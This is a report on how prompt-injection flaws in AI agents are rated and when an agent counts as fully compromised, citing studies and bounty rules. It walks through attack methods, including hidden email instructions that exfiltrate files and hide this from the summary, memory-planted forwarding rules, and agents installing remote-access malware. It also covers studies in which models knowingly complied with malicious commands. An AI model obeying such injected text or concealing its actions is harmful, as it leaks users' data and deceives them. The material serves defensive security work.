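# When a prompt injection into an AI agent is rated critical, and what counts as full compromise

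## What is an injection into an agent, and who rates its severity?

Prompt injection, a term dating from 2022, is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which an attacker's text makes the model follow instructions that neither its operator nor its user authorised. If the software is a chatbot that can only write replies, a successful attack produces a bad reply. An agent is a language model that works towards a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results, so a successful attack can make it take actions such as sending a message or deleting a file. Someone then rates the flaw's severity, usually as low, medium, high or critical. The rating affects how soon the vendor fixes the flaw, how much the person who found it earns, and how alarming the public warning sounds.

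### The agent loop

One example of an agent is OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works. A program assembles a prompt from the operator's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with arguments the model has chosen. After a tool call, the program runs the function, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

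In this arrangement, the model has no direct access to files or the network. It writes requests that the surrounding program carries out, so any hard limit on what the agent can do must be enforced by that program or by the tools. Codex, for example, runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment with controlled access to files and the network, but Bolin notes that the sandbox doesn't cover tools from other suppliers, which must enforce their own restrictions. The prompt also grows as the agent works, so a web page fetched at step three is still there at step thirty, next to the user's request, unless the program has condensed the history to save space.

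### Why content can act as an instruction

All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Developers label the parts with roles. In OpenAI's interface, the operator's system and developer messages take priority over the user's, and the model is supposed to treat text returned by a tool as information, not instructions. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence, and the model tends to follow them because it was trained to.

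In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says he thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so the data can never run as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that has its own authority and can be manipulated into using it on an outsider's behalf.

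*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how role labels fail. The researchers trained classifiers on models' internal activations to recognise which role label surrounded a passage, using identical web text under every label so that the classifiers could learn nothing from the wording. They then tested the classifiers on a conversation processed by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. The classifiers gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of being reasoning of 85% under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's, so style outweighed the label. Role confusion, by the same measure, also correlated with the success of real attacks. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the injected text caused the least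 confusion and 70% where it caused the most. A further experiment supports a causal reading. When the researchers planted forged reasoning in prompts and then reworded it to remove the characteristic style while keeping the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

An injection is direct when the attacker is the user and types it in. It is indirect when it arrives in content that the agent reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview.

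Direct and indirect injections differ in severity because the attackers start with different access. A user who injects directly already has an account and everything it permits, so the flaw is only as serious as what they gain beyond that. They can gain a lot when the agent serves many people. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an investment assistant and attacked it in nine ways. In several of these attacks, a malicious request reached things no customer should have access to, including another customer's data and an access token for the underlying cloud service. One of the nine attacks was indirect and required no account. The attacker only needed the assistant to read a malicious web page, which made it leak a user's conversation history.

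The attacker's text need not look out of place, either. Agents increasingly load "skills", folders of instructions and scripts that users install from third parties. In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) hid malicious lines in such files. One line, in a skill for making presentations, told the agent to back up every edited document to an outside server. Because a skill consists entirely of instructions, it does little good to tell the agent to ignore instructions found in data. The attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time against agents running frontier models.

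Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, though the terms often get mixed up. Simon Willison, the developer who named prompt injection, complained about this in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack that exploits an application's joining of trusted and untrusted text and cannot occur without it (definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). The categories can overlap, since a user can break a chatbot's policies by imitating its operator's instructions, and Ye and colleagues count that as an injection too.

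Raters mostly avoid the argument by judging an injection by its results. Microsoft's severity table for AI systems requires an injection to have a specific security impact. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft files the report as a "content-related issue" and assesses it under separate principles. *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from the bounty platform Intigriti, makes a similar distinction. It treats an injection that gets a customer-service chatbot to look up a stranger's order as a confidentiality flaw, which ordinary scoring can handle. Biased or offensive answers can harm people and brands in ways the usual scores don't cover.

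### One injected run

The example from here on is an imaginary mail assistant with tools to read the user's inbox, search the user's files and send mail from the user's address. An attacker sends the user an email that looks like a routine supplier query. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, the attacker instructs the assistant to find files that mention bank details, mail their contents to an outside address and leave all this out of any summary.

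1. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The program places the request in the prompt, after the operator's instructions and the list of tools.
2. The model returns a call to the inbox tool. The program runs it and appends the new messages to the prompt, the hostile one among them.
3. The program queries the model again. The prompt now contains the user's request and the attacker's. If the model follows the attacker's, its next output is a call to the file search with the attacker's search terms.
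4. The program runs the search. The user is entitled to read these files, so the permission check passes, and the results join the prompt.
5. The model returns a call to the mail tool, with the file contents as the body and the attacker's address as the recipient. The program sends the message.
6. The model writes a tidy summary of the morning's mail.

Every tool worked as designed, and the user's settings allowed each call. The user did nothing in response to the hostile email and may never have opened it, which makes the attack zero-click.

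The run could have gone differently at step 3. The model might have ignored the paragraph. It might have followed only part of it and dropped one message from the summary. That would still be a hijack, which means any success in changing what the agent does, however small. Or the attacker might have been able to dictate any call to any of the three tools, which is roughly what this report means by full compromise of the agent. David C advises designers to assume this last outcome and to judge the impact by the worst that could happen if the attacker had the tools directly. That is a sensible upper bound for designing a system, but a rater has to judge the result of a particular email, which may be much less severe.

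### Severity, likelihood and priority

Severity is how bad a flaw is if someone exploits it. Likelihood is the chance that someone will. Priority is how early a particular organisation should fix it, given both of those and its own circumstances. A flaw can be high on one and low on another. For example, if a company has switched off its mail assistant's ability to send anything, it has less reason to hurry, but the vendor's severity rating for the hostile email doesn't change.

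The most widely used severity scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a set of rated properties into a number from 0 to 10. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". Other tools address likelihood. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that a flaw will be exploited, and the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists flaws that attackers have already used. In practice, likelihood also affects severity ratings. Microsoft considers ease of exploitation when it sets a severity level, which makes it harder to rate an email that hijacks an AI assistant on one attempt in ten.

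In June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which changed how quickly US federal agencies must patch flaws. Agencies no longer have to rank flaws by CVSS score, and the new deadlines bind in every case from about December 7, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists four factors that now determine urgency: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the whole exploit, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control. Agencies have three days to patch a catalogued flaw in a publicly reachable system if the exploit can run automatically or gives the attacker total control, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize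 Security Patches Based on Risk* explains. For less dangerous combinations, they have 14 or 60 days, or can wait for the next major upgrade.

Elsewhere, the severity label still affects how soon a flaw is fixed and how much a researcher is paid for reporting it. Microsoft says it always prioritises fixing critical and important flaws in its online services; "important" is its second-highest level. Bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, set their payments by severity. *AI Security Bounty Engagement Best Practices*, a guide from HackerOne, one of the large bounty platforms, recommends minimum payments for AI products that have had basic testing and higher ones for products that researchers have already tested thoroughly. The table matches the severity bands by rank, but Microsoft assigns its labels for injections by consequence, without computing a score.

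| Band | CVSS score (versions 3 and 4) | Microsoft's label | HackerOne: basic testing | HackerOne: thorough testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 9.0–10.0 | Critical | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| High | 7.0–8.9 | Important | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Medium | 4.0–6.9 | Moderate | $750 | $2,000 |
| Low | 0.1–3.9 | Low | $250 | $500 |

### Who assigns the rating

Several parties may rate the same hostile email. The finder usually proposes a severity in the report, and has money and reputation at stake in the rating. The vendor knows what the assistant can reach and publishes the advisory that customers read, but a critical rating of its own product would embarrass it. If the report comes through a bounty programme, a triager reproduces the attack and applies the programme's criteria, which may differ from the vendor's public ones.

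The fourth party is NIST, which runs the public National Vulnerability Database. The database covers flaws that have a CVE identifier, the standard catalogue number for a publicly disclosed vulnerability. NIST used to add its own severity score to every entry, even when the submitter had supplied one. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April NIST (2026) announced that it would stop doing this routinely, though anyone may request a separate score. The submitter is often the vendor, so the vendor's score may now be the only one on the record. NIST's scores were always an imperfect check, because its staff work from what others disclose. When a vendor withholds details of a flaw, NIST assumes the worst, and it gives an entry with no details at all a 10.0.

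Most of the disagreement over injections is about whether to rate them high or critical. Moving from high to critical raises the payout more than any other step in both of HackerOne's recommended scales, and the lower ratings often don't apply. In Microsoft's table, an injection that steals another user's data or acts with that user's privileges is either critical or important, and one that only alters the output gets no severity rating. The difference between high and critical can be very small. In HackerOne's sample criteria, using an assistant to change another user's password or permissions is critical, while making it modify another user's settings is high.

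## When is an agent fully compromised?

An attacker has hijacked the mail assistant whether they can make it leave one message out of a summary or send any file to anyone. It helps to rank such outcomes by how much the attacker controls.

| Level | What the attacker controls | Example with the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Altered answer | The text the user reads | The summary leaves out a warning from the bank |
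| 2. Fixed call | One particular tool call, or a set sequence of calls | The assistant mails one file to one address |
| 3. Free choice of calls | Any tool, with any arguments the agent's permissions allow | The assistant searches for whatever the attacker names and writes to anyone as the user |
| 4. Lasting control | The same, in later steps or sessions | An instruction saved in the assistant's memory puts the attacker back in control each morning |
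| 5. Host or other systems | Code outside any sandbox, or systems beyond the agent's own tools | The attacker installs a program on the server that runs the assistant |

The levels rank outcomes, and an attacker doesn't have to pass through them in order. If a single fixed call runs a harmful command on an unprotected machine, the attacker reaches the host directly.

In the run described earlier, the assistant searched for bank details and mailed them out. The attacker may have been able to trigger only those calls, or may have been free to choose others, and the log would look the same in either case. The attacker had a free choice if a different email could have produced different calls, such as a search for medical letters or a message to the user's employer.

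A published success rate may not show whether an agent is fully compromised, because researchers often choose the outcome in advance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios, each with its own harmful target action. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker controls the text of a fake marketing message. To win, the attacker had to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Contestants knew the exact tool call they needed, so a win shows that the attacker could trigger that call, but not whether the same attacker could have triggered any other.

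### Where full compromise begins

An agent is fully compromised once an attacker can make it call any of its tools with any arguments. The agent acts only through its tools, so the attacker can then do everything the agent can. An attacker who can trigger only a fixed call cannot use most of those abilities. Full compromise does not require lasting control, which gives the attacker more time but no new abilities, or control of the host, which is a separate system.

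The closest published support comes from Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree for deciding how urgently to deal with a flaw. One of its questions is whether the technical impact is partial or total, a distinction that CISA's June directive on patching also uses. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, gives three tests for total impact in *Gathering Information About Technical Impact*. The impact is total if the attacker can install and run arbitrary software, trigger every action the vulnerable component can perform, or get an account with full privileges over it. For an agent, triggering every action is almost the same as free choice of calls. CERT/CC describes the tests as evolving heuristics and invites counterexamples, so they shouldn't be treated as a strict definition.

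Some outcomes that require less control also count as "total" under SSVC. One is the disclosure of all information on the system. Another, according to CISA's own guide to SSVC (2022), is a leak of credentials that give the attacker total control of the component. Suppose the assistant's file search turns up a saved access token for the user's mail account, and the assistant mails that one file to the attacker. This is a fixed call on the scale above, but CISA's answer is better because the attacker can now read and send the user's mail directly, without the model. A rater therefore has to consider what access the attacker has after the call as well as the call itself.

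Microsoft's definition of a compromised agent is much broader. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025), from the company's AI Red Team, applies the term "agent compromise" when an attacker's instructions break an agent's guardrails and introduce something malicious. In its example, an attacker's prompt makes an agent refuse every later request but doesn't let the attacker read a file or send a message. CISA treats denial of service as a form of limited control, so the same event would be partial under SSVC. The broad definition suits a catalogue of failures, but it's a poor guide to severity because it covers both an agent that has stopped working and one that gives away its user's files.

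Another of the red team's terms, "agent action abuse", fits the mail assistant better. It means that an attacker uses the agent's ability to act while the agent continues its original task, just as the assistant still writes its summary after sending the stolen files.

The Microsoft red team's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds a category called goal hijacking, in which instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal "without fully compromising the underlying agent". Microsoft therefore recognises a state short of full compromise, though its announcement gives no test for telling the two apart. One test could be whether the attacker can freely choose the agent's calls. If the attacker can only substitute goals that resemble the user's task, much of what the agent can do remains outside the attacker's control, but if any goal can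 be substituted, goal hijacking is no different from full compromise.

A model's refusal can make an attacker's control look weaker than it is. An assistant might follow an injected instruction to forward an invoice but refuse one to send a threatening letter. Strictly, that is less than full compromise, but the program that runs the tools enforces permissions and not the model's refusals, so a better-written prompt may get past them. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats jailbreaking as the equivalent of privilege escalation for this reason, although privilege escalation in ordinary software gives an account rights it lacked, while jailbreaking gets the model to use abilities it already had.

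An attacker may also be limited by not knowing which tools the agent has. But when Microsoft spent a year attacking deployed agents, many of its most damaging attacks began by extracting details of the system's design, and often the testers only had to ask. Brodt and colleagues note that the injected prompt can also have the model report which files and tools are available. An attack that succeeded once with a single known tool may therefore be a poor measure of what the next attacker could do.

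### Control that lasts

Many agents store notes about the user and read them back in later sessions. An injected instruction that gets into this memory can remain there even after the email that carried it is deleted.

Bryan and colleagues tested this on a mail assistant they built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They sent it one email, disguised as a question about documentation, with an instruction to remember to forward future emails about the company's code to an outside address. The assistant, which decided for itself what to memorise, saved the instruction. It then forwarded four of ten later emails about code, and replied to the other six without checking its memory. The researchers then changed the operator's instructions to encourage the assistant to check its memory before every reply, as any developer might do to improve the product, and the success rate rose to over 80%. The assistant handled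 unrelated emails normally, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

The attacker in this experiment had lasting control of a single action. This result doesn't fit the scale well, because the scale places lasting control above free choice and the attacker had only the former. The duration of control and its breadth are separate, and a narrow forwarding rule that runs for six months could leak more than an afternoon of complete control. A rater should therefore record both. An attack counts as full compromise only if the control is broad enough, however long it lasts.

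An agent that has saved an attacker's instruction but not acted on it is not yet under the attacker's control, though it may still be unsafe. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) calls a model a "latent carrier" if it stores the instruction every time but never carries it out. This distinction is useful but easy to get wrong in testing. In an initial screen of 21 models, the researchers gave the agents no malicious document to retrieve, and none of the models leaked data. When they made such a document available, the four Gemini models from the screen leaked data in one to ten out of ten runs. The researchers now regard the earlier result as an artefact of the test.

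Brodt and colleagues attach more importance to persistence than the scale above does. They divide attacks into seven stages, which they call a kill chain, a security term for the sequence of steps in an attack:

1. Initial access, which is the injection itself.
2. Privilege escalation, by jailbreaking the model.
3. Reconnaissance of the files and tools within reach.
4. Persistence, in memory or in documents that the agent will read again.
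5. Command and control, in which the agent keeps fetching new orders from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement to other agents, users or systems.
7. Actions on objective, such as theft or fraud.

Command and control requires persistence in this scheme, because an attacker needs a lasting foothold to keep sending instructions. An agent can be fully compromised without such remote control, though. An attacker can put every instruction in one email, and will still have the stolen files after the session ends. Requiring remote control would also exclude nearly all recorded cases, since only two of the 36 incidents and studies that Brodt and colleagues examined involved remote control through prompts alone. In October 2024, a researcher planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it fetch new commands from a page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In January 2026, an attack called Reprompt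 made Microsoft Copilot repeatedly collect new prompts from the attacker's server for as long as the session lasted.

The number of stages in an attack doesn't measure its severity, and Brodt and colleagues don't claim it does. They say attackers may skip or merge stages. By their breakdown, 22 of the 36 cases passed through four or more stages (their abstract gives 21), and none passed through more than five. Morris II, an experimental worm that spread between email assistants, took five stages to steal data and send spam, while an attack on the coding agent Devin took three to put malware on the machine.

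### From the agent to its host

CISA explains that "total" control is relative to the component that contains the flaw. This is the best argument for distinguishing compromise of an agent from compromise of its host. An attacker who can freely choose a mail assistant's tool calls has total control of the assistant but may have none over the server it runs on. If the assistant serves a thousand customers, that attacker reads one customer's mail, while an attacker who controls the server might read everyone's.

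The repairs also differ. The owner of a hijacked agent can recover it by ending the session, deleting the hostile email, clearing the memory and replacing any leaked credentials, but these steps don't remove a program that the attacker has installed on the host. In the Devin case, a malicious web page led the agent to run code that installed Sliver, a remote-control tool, and the attacker could then work without the model. Brodt and colleagues count code execution as the most severe class of outcome partly because it can start a new, conventional attack that doesn't involve prompts.

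An attacker who takes over an agent that writes and runs code can run arbitrary software, which meets one of CERT/CC's tests for total impact. But if the code stays inside a sandbox, it has only done what the agent was allowed to do, and only the agent is compromised. The host is compromised if the code escapes the sandbox or if there was never a sandbox.

An attacker can also reach other systems without running any code on the host. Morris II used each infected assistant's ordinary ability to send email to copy the malicious prompt into outgoing messages, which other people's assistants then read. The compromise spread to more agents while every host stayed intact, and for the victims that could be worse than losing one server.

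Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested how easily a malicious prompt could make an agent give an attacker remote access to its host machine. They built agents from 18 models, in versions dated between November 2024 and July 2025. Each agent could run terminal commands on a Linux virtual machine with ordinary user rights. The prompt contained an encoded program, commands to unpack it and run it in the background, and a message pressing the agent to comply. The program was designed to connect to a second machine, which represented the attacker's, and give it remote access. They counted an attack as successful if the second machine received the connection.

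The researchers delivered the prompt in three ways. When they typed it in directly, 17 of the 18 models installed and ran the malware. Fifteen did so when the prompt was hidden as tiny white text in a document that the agent retrieved while answering an innocent question. All 18 ran the commands when one agent read the document and passed them to another. In the hidden-document test, every agent that ran the malware also answered the user's question correctly.

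Lupinacci and colleagues used six versions of the prompt, ran each up to three times, and called a model vulnerable if a single trial succeeded, so 17 out of 18 is not a 94% success rate. They also gave the agents only minimal security instructions, because they wanted to test the models' own judgement. In the direct test, the attacker is the user, who gains something only if the agent runs on someone else's machine. The hidden-document test is closer to the mail assistant's hostile email, and its most effective prompt succeeded 78% of the time.

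Five of the models recognised the direct request as malicious and carried it out anyway. Lupinacci and colleagues sum this up as "capability implies permission", meaning that the models treated having a tool as authority to use it. A conventional program has a separate check on whether a user may do what the software can do, but these agents had no check on individual commands beyond the model's own judgement. The phrase describes the behaviour well but is less convincing as an explanation, because the prompts also demanded immediate action and told the agent not to ask for confirmation. The study can't separate the effect of having the tool from the effect of that pressure.

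Developers may not want to give a mail assistant a terminal, so the researchers gave three of the models a tool that was only supposed to run ping, which checks whether another computer is reachable. The attacker's text put a second command after the computer's address, the model copied the whole string into the tool call, and the tool ran both commands. All three models failed in this way, whether the text came from the user or from a document. When a second agent relayed the request, the receiving agent extracted just the address, and the attack failed. But the attack succeeded through a second agent when the tool was built on a file-search program that has an option for running commands on the files it finds. In each successful case, the attacker took over the host with a single call to a harmless-sounding tool.

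### What has changed with newer models

The models in the malware study are well over a year old, and newer ones are much harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition covering 13 models, including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 families. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

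The two studies count different things, so these far lower rates can't be compared directly with 17 out of 18. All 13 models failed at least once, so all would be vulnerable by the malware study's rule. They also faced thousands of attempts instead of 18. Dziemian and colleagues consider their results an upper bound for attacks of this kind, since contestants could see the conversation they were attacking. However, most scenarios required the agent to hide the harmful action from the user, so an attack that worked but showed in the reply could count as unsuccessful.

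Results since then have varied with the setting. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reported. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one of the first 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

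Claude Opus 5 followed in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

The malware study is therefore out of date as an estimate of how often a current model would install malware on request, but it's still good evidence of what happens when an agent with an unprotected terminal obeys.

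Under SSVC, an attack that offers only a low chance of total control counts as partial. CISA defines "low" to mean that the attacker can't reasonably make enough attempts to succeed. An attacker can easily send many emails, so an attack on the mail assistant that works one time in fifty could still count as total, unless a filter or rate limit prevents enough attempts.

### Why more control can mean less harm

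An agent's abilities limit the harm an attacker can do, however much control the attacker gains. Suppose the mail assistant could read only a folder of public newsletters and write only drafts, which the user had to send. An attacker who dictated every call would have full control of the assistant but could do little more than read newsletters and write unwanted drafts.

A stronger agent can do serious harm with one tool call. In November 2024, someone talked Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, into transferring $47,000. The attacker didn't need the agent's other abilities. Some of the target actions in the competition were smaller still. Marking an email as read is about the most trivial thing a mail assistant can do, but the user could lose a contract if that email was the only reminder of the deadline.

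This is why vendors tend to rate injections by their consequences, and why SSVC uses technical impact as only one of several inputs. In CISA's decision tree, a flaw that gives total control but shows no sign of exploitation gets the least urgent response, "Track", if its potential effect on essential services and public well-being is medium or lower. A flaw that gives only partial control gets at least "Attend", two levels higher, if attackers are already exploiting it and can automate the attack.

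## Where do published severity rules draw the line between critical and high?

The published rules for rating injections into agents mostly agree that, to reach even the bottom of the scale, an attack has to harm someone other than the attacker and do more than produce a strange answer. They differ on what belongs at the top. One rule puts a theft through the mail assistant in the highest band because nobody had to click anything, another puts it there because of what the attacker stole, and a third excludes it from the top payout. None of the rules has a criterion for whether the attacker can freely choose the agent's tool calls, so full compromise of the agent is not a threshold in any of them.

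### One click between critical and important

Microsoft's table for AI systems rates a prompt injection critical or important, the next level down, if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf. The rating depends only on whether the attack needs no user interaction, which makes it critical, or some, such as "one or more clicks", which makes it important.

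This can produce odd results. A hostile email that makes the mail assistant send a single file to a single address, without any action by the user, is rated critical. An email that gives the attacker every tool with any arguments, but only after the user clicks a link, is rated important, although the attacker can do far more with it. The value of the data doesn't affect the rating either, so the table, read literally, puts the zero-click theft of a trivial file above the one-click theft of a company's passwords. Microsoft treats the table as a guideline and also considers ease of exploitation, so its staff could correct such a result. But zero-click attacks are usually easier to exploit, so considering ease of exploitation would usually support the same ranking.

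Microsoft described the rule differently when it introduced it. In *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), severity depended on how a product used the manipulated response. It was higher if other users saw the response or if the product used it to make decisions that affected them. If only the attacker saw the response, the attack was out of scope. The announcement did not mention clicks. It did include a rough test of control, under which making the model perform a completely different task counted as a vulnerability but inserting irrelevant information did not. In the current table, the injection must have a specific security impact instead.

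The idea that user interaction can lower a rating comes from Microsoft's older rules for Windows, which derive from the same in-house rating scheme as the AI table. Staff may reduce a critical flaw to important if it affects only server software and the attacker needs "extensive" interaction from a user to compromise the server. Extensive interaction covers typing in a web address by hand or clicking through a dialog box that asks for a decision. It doesn't cover clicking a link in an email, previewing a message or opening a file that shows no warning. Microsoft says the aim is to distinguish attacks that spread quickly from those that slow down because each victim has to act.

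Ratings fall much more easily under the AI table. If an attack requires the user to follow a link in an email, an injection drops from critical to important, while a Windows flaw would keep its rating.

The two sets of rules also differ on how much harm a critical rating requires. In the Windows rules for servers and ordinary computers, every critical entry involves running code or gaining privileges the attacker shouldn't have, which is close to compromise of the machine. Theft of personal information is rated important at most. An injection can be rated critical for theft alone, so it can do less harm than a critical Windows flaw, but it has to work with less help from the victim.

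### What counts as interaction with an agent

User interaction is harder to define for an agent than for a web browser, because someone has usually asked the agent to do something. The mail assistant's user triggered the attack by asking for a summary, but would have asked for one even if the hostile email had never arrived. Microsoft gives "zero click" as an example of no interaction but doesn't say whether an ordinary request to an agent counts as a click.

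0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, is more explicit. It began accepting reports about agents in March 2026, and Eddings explained in *0DIN Expands* (2026) that it would judge them on the type of violation, the size of the impact, the way the attack reaches the victim and the range of products affected. It recognises three kinds of delivery:

- **Zero-click**, which it ranks high. The malicious text takes effect when the agent processes a document, email attachment or other source.
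- **Passive trigger**, which it ranks medium. The victim does something routine, such as opening a file or visiting a page.
- **Active deception**, which it ranks low. The attacker has to persuade the victim to take a particular step that looks legitimate.

0DIN pays nothing for an attack in which the victim has to paste the attacker's prompt into the agent.

Eddings illustrates the most valuable kind of report with a GitHub issue, a public post where anyone can describe a problem with a piece of software. Text hidden in the issue makes coding agents leak the project's secrets. He counts this attack as zero-click because the user only has the agent review the issue. By the same reasoning, asking the mail assistant for a summary does not count as user interaction, so the attack on it is also zero-click.

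His example of active deception is a request to review a proposed code change, which is nearly the same activity, so the difference must be that the attacker persuaded the victim to do it. That could be hard to establish from a log, and it could vary between victims. A developer who reviews every proposal needs no persuading, but a colleague who rarely looks at them might need a convincing message.

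### What the attacker took or changed

0DIN classifies violations as read, write or execute, depending on whether the agent disclosed data, changed it or ran code. It places each in one of three impact tiers, with no critical tier above high. Every qualifying report must involve private data.

| Impact | Read | Write | Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Passwords and keys, a full database, personal data at scale | A persistent backdoor, malicious code inserted into software | Arbitrary commands, persistent malware |
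| Medium | Sensitive business data, conversation histories, source code | Changes to files, or to settings that affect security | Limited commands, code inside a sandbox |
| Low | Internal documentation, non-sensitive private files | Temporary changes to private data | Commands with limited impact |

The theft through the mail assistant is a read violation. Its impact is probably medium, because one person's bank details are not personal data at scale, but it would be high if the stolen files included a password. 0DIN scores jailbreaks with a weighted formula, but Eddings gives no formula for combining the four factors for agents. He says only that the highest-value reports have a high impact, need no click and affect several platforms. A triager would have to decide how to rank a high-impact attack that needs a click against a medium-impact attack that doesn't.

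0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $1,000 to $5,000 for a read violation, $2,500 to $7,500 for a write violation and $5,000 to $15,000 for an execute violation. Only an execute violation can reach its "severe" price level of $15,000, which is above "high" at $5,000. A zero-click theft of an entire customer database would be critical under Microsoft's table for AI systems, but as a read violation it could earn no more than 0DIN's high price.

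These prices give a finder a reason to argue about which category a violation belongs in. Eddings limits execute violations to running code or commands, but 0DIN's scope page also includes network requests to attacker-controlled infrastructure and actions on third-party systems. Stolen data usually has to travel to such infrastructure. If sending the user's files to the attacker's mail server counts as an execute violation, the minimum payment equals the maximum for a read violation.

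Google also pays more for unauthorised changes than for theft, though the gap is smaller. In October 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate reward programme for Google's AI products, with a single set of rules for security flaws and abuse. The top category is rogue actions, which, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, are attacks that change a victim's account or data in a way that clearly harms security. The second is the theft of sensitive data. These correspond to the two key risks of agents that Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) identified in a Google paper earlier that year.

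SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists Google's maximum payments. Reporting a flaw that allows a rogue action earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product, such as Search, Gemini Apps or the main Workspace applications, and up to $15,000 in a standard product, such as AI Studio. Reporting one that allows theft of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either group and up to $10,000 in other products. Bonuses for a report's quality and novelty can raise a payment to $30,000, according to TechRadar.

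One of Google's examples closely resembles the attack on the mail assistant. OODA Loop describes an injection that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker, which Google classes as theft. An injection that makes Google Home unlock a door is a rogue action. Google excludes prompt injections as content problems, alongside jailbreaks, but pays for an injection that leads to one of the listed harms. Press accounts can therefore look contradictory, because SecurityWeek also reports that prompt injections are out of scope.

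Google's two highest categories apply whether or not the victim had to click. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* describes a lower category, "context manipulation", as persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment without significant user interaction. Planting an instruction in an assistant's memory would fit this description. The maximum reward for it is $5,000, a quarter of the maximum for a rogue action, according to Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*. Google therefore pays relatively little for lasting control alone. The finder can expect more if the planted instruction later makes the assistant steal mail, because the reward panel pays the highest amount that any of the tables allows.

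These are prices, not severity ratings. A company may pay more to attract researchers to a neglected product, and Google pays more for flagship products partly to direct attention to them. Still, the order of the categories shows which harms Google most wants researchers to report.

Microsoft's classification for online services also rates many flaws by the data at risk. A flaw is usually critical if it exposes "highly confidential" data, including payment data, customer data and software tokens, and important if the data is merely "confidential", such as private source code. Missing access controls that expose another customer's sensitive data are critical, regardless of whether the attack requires a click. The classification does consider interaction in its examples of cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in someone else's browser. In the critical example, the attacker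 steals session tokens with no action by the victim. The example one level down involves the same theft but doesn't specify that the victim takes no action.

Microsoft uses the sensitivity of data elsewhere in the AI table. Extracting what other users typed into a model is rated important if the material is confidential or highly confidential, and low otherwise. An engineer rating two flaws in one assistant might have to consider how sensitive the data is for the first and whether the attack needs a click for the second.

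### Sandboxes and full control

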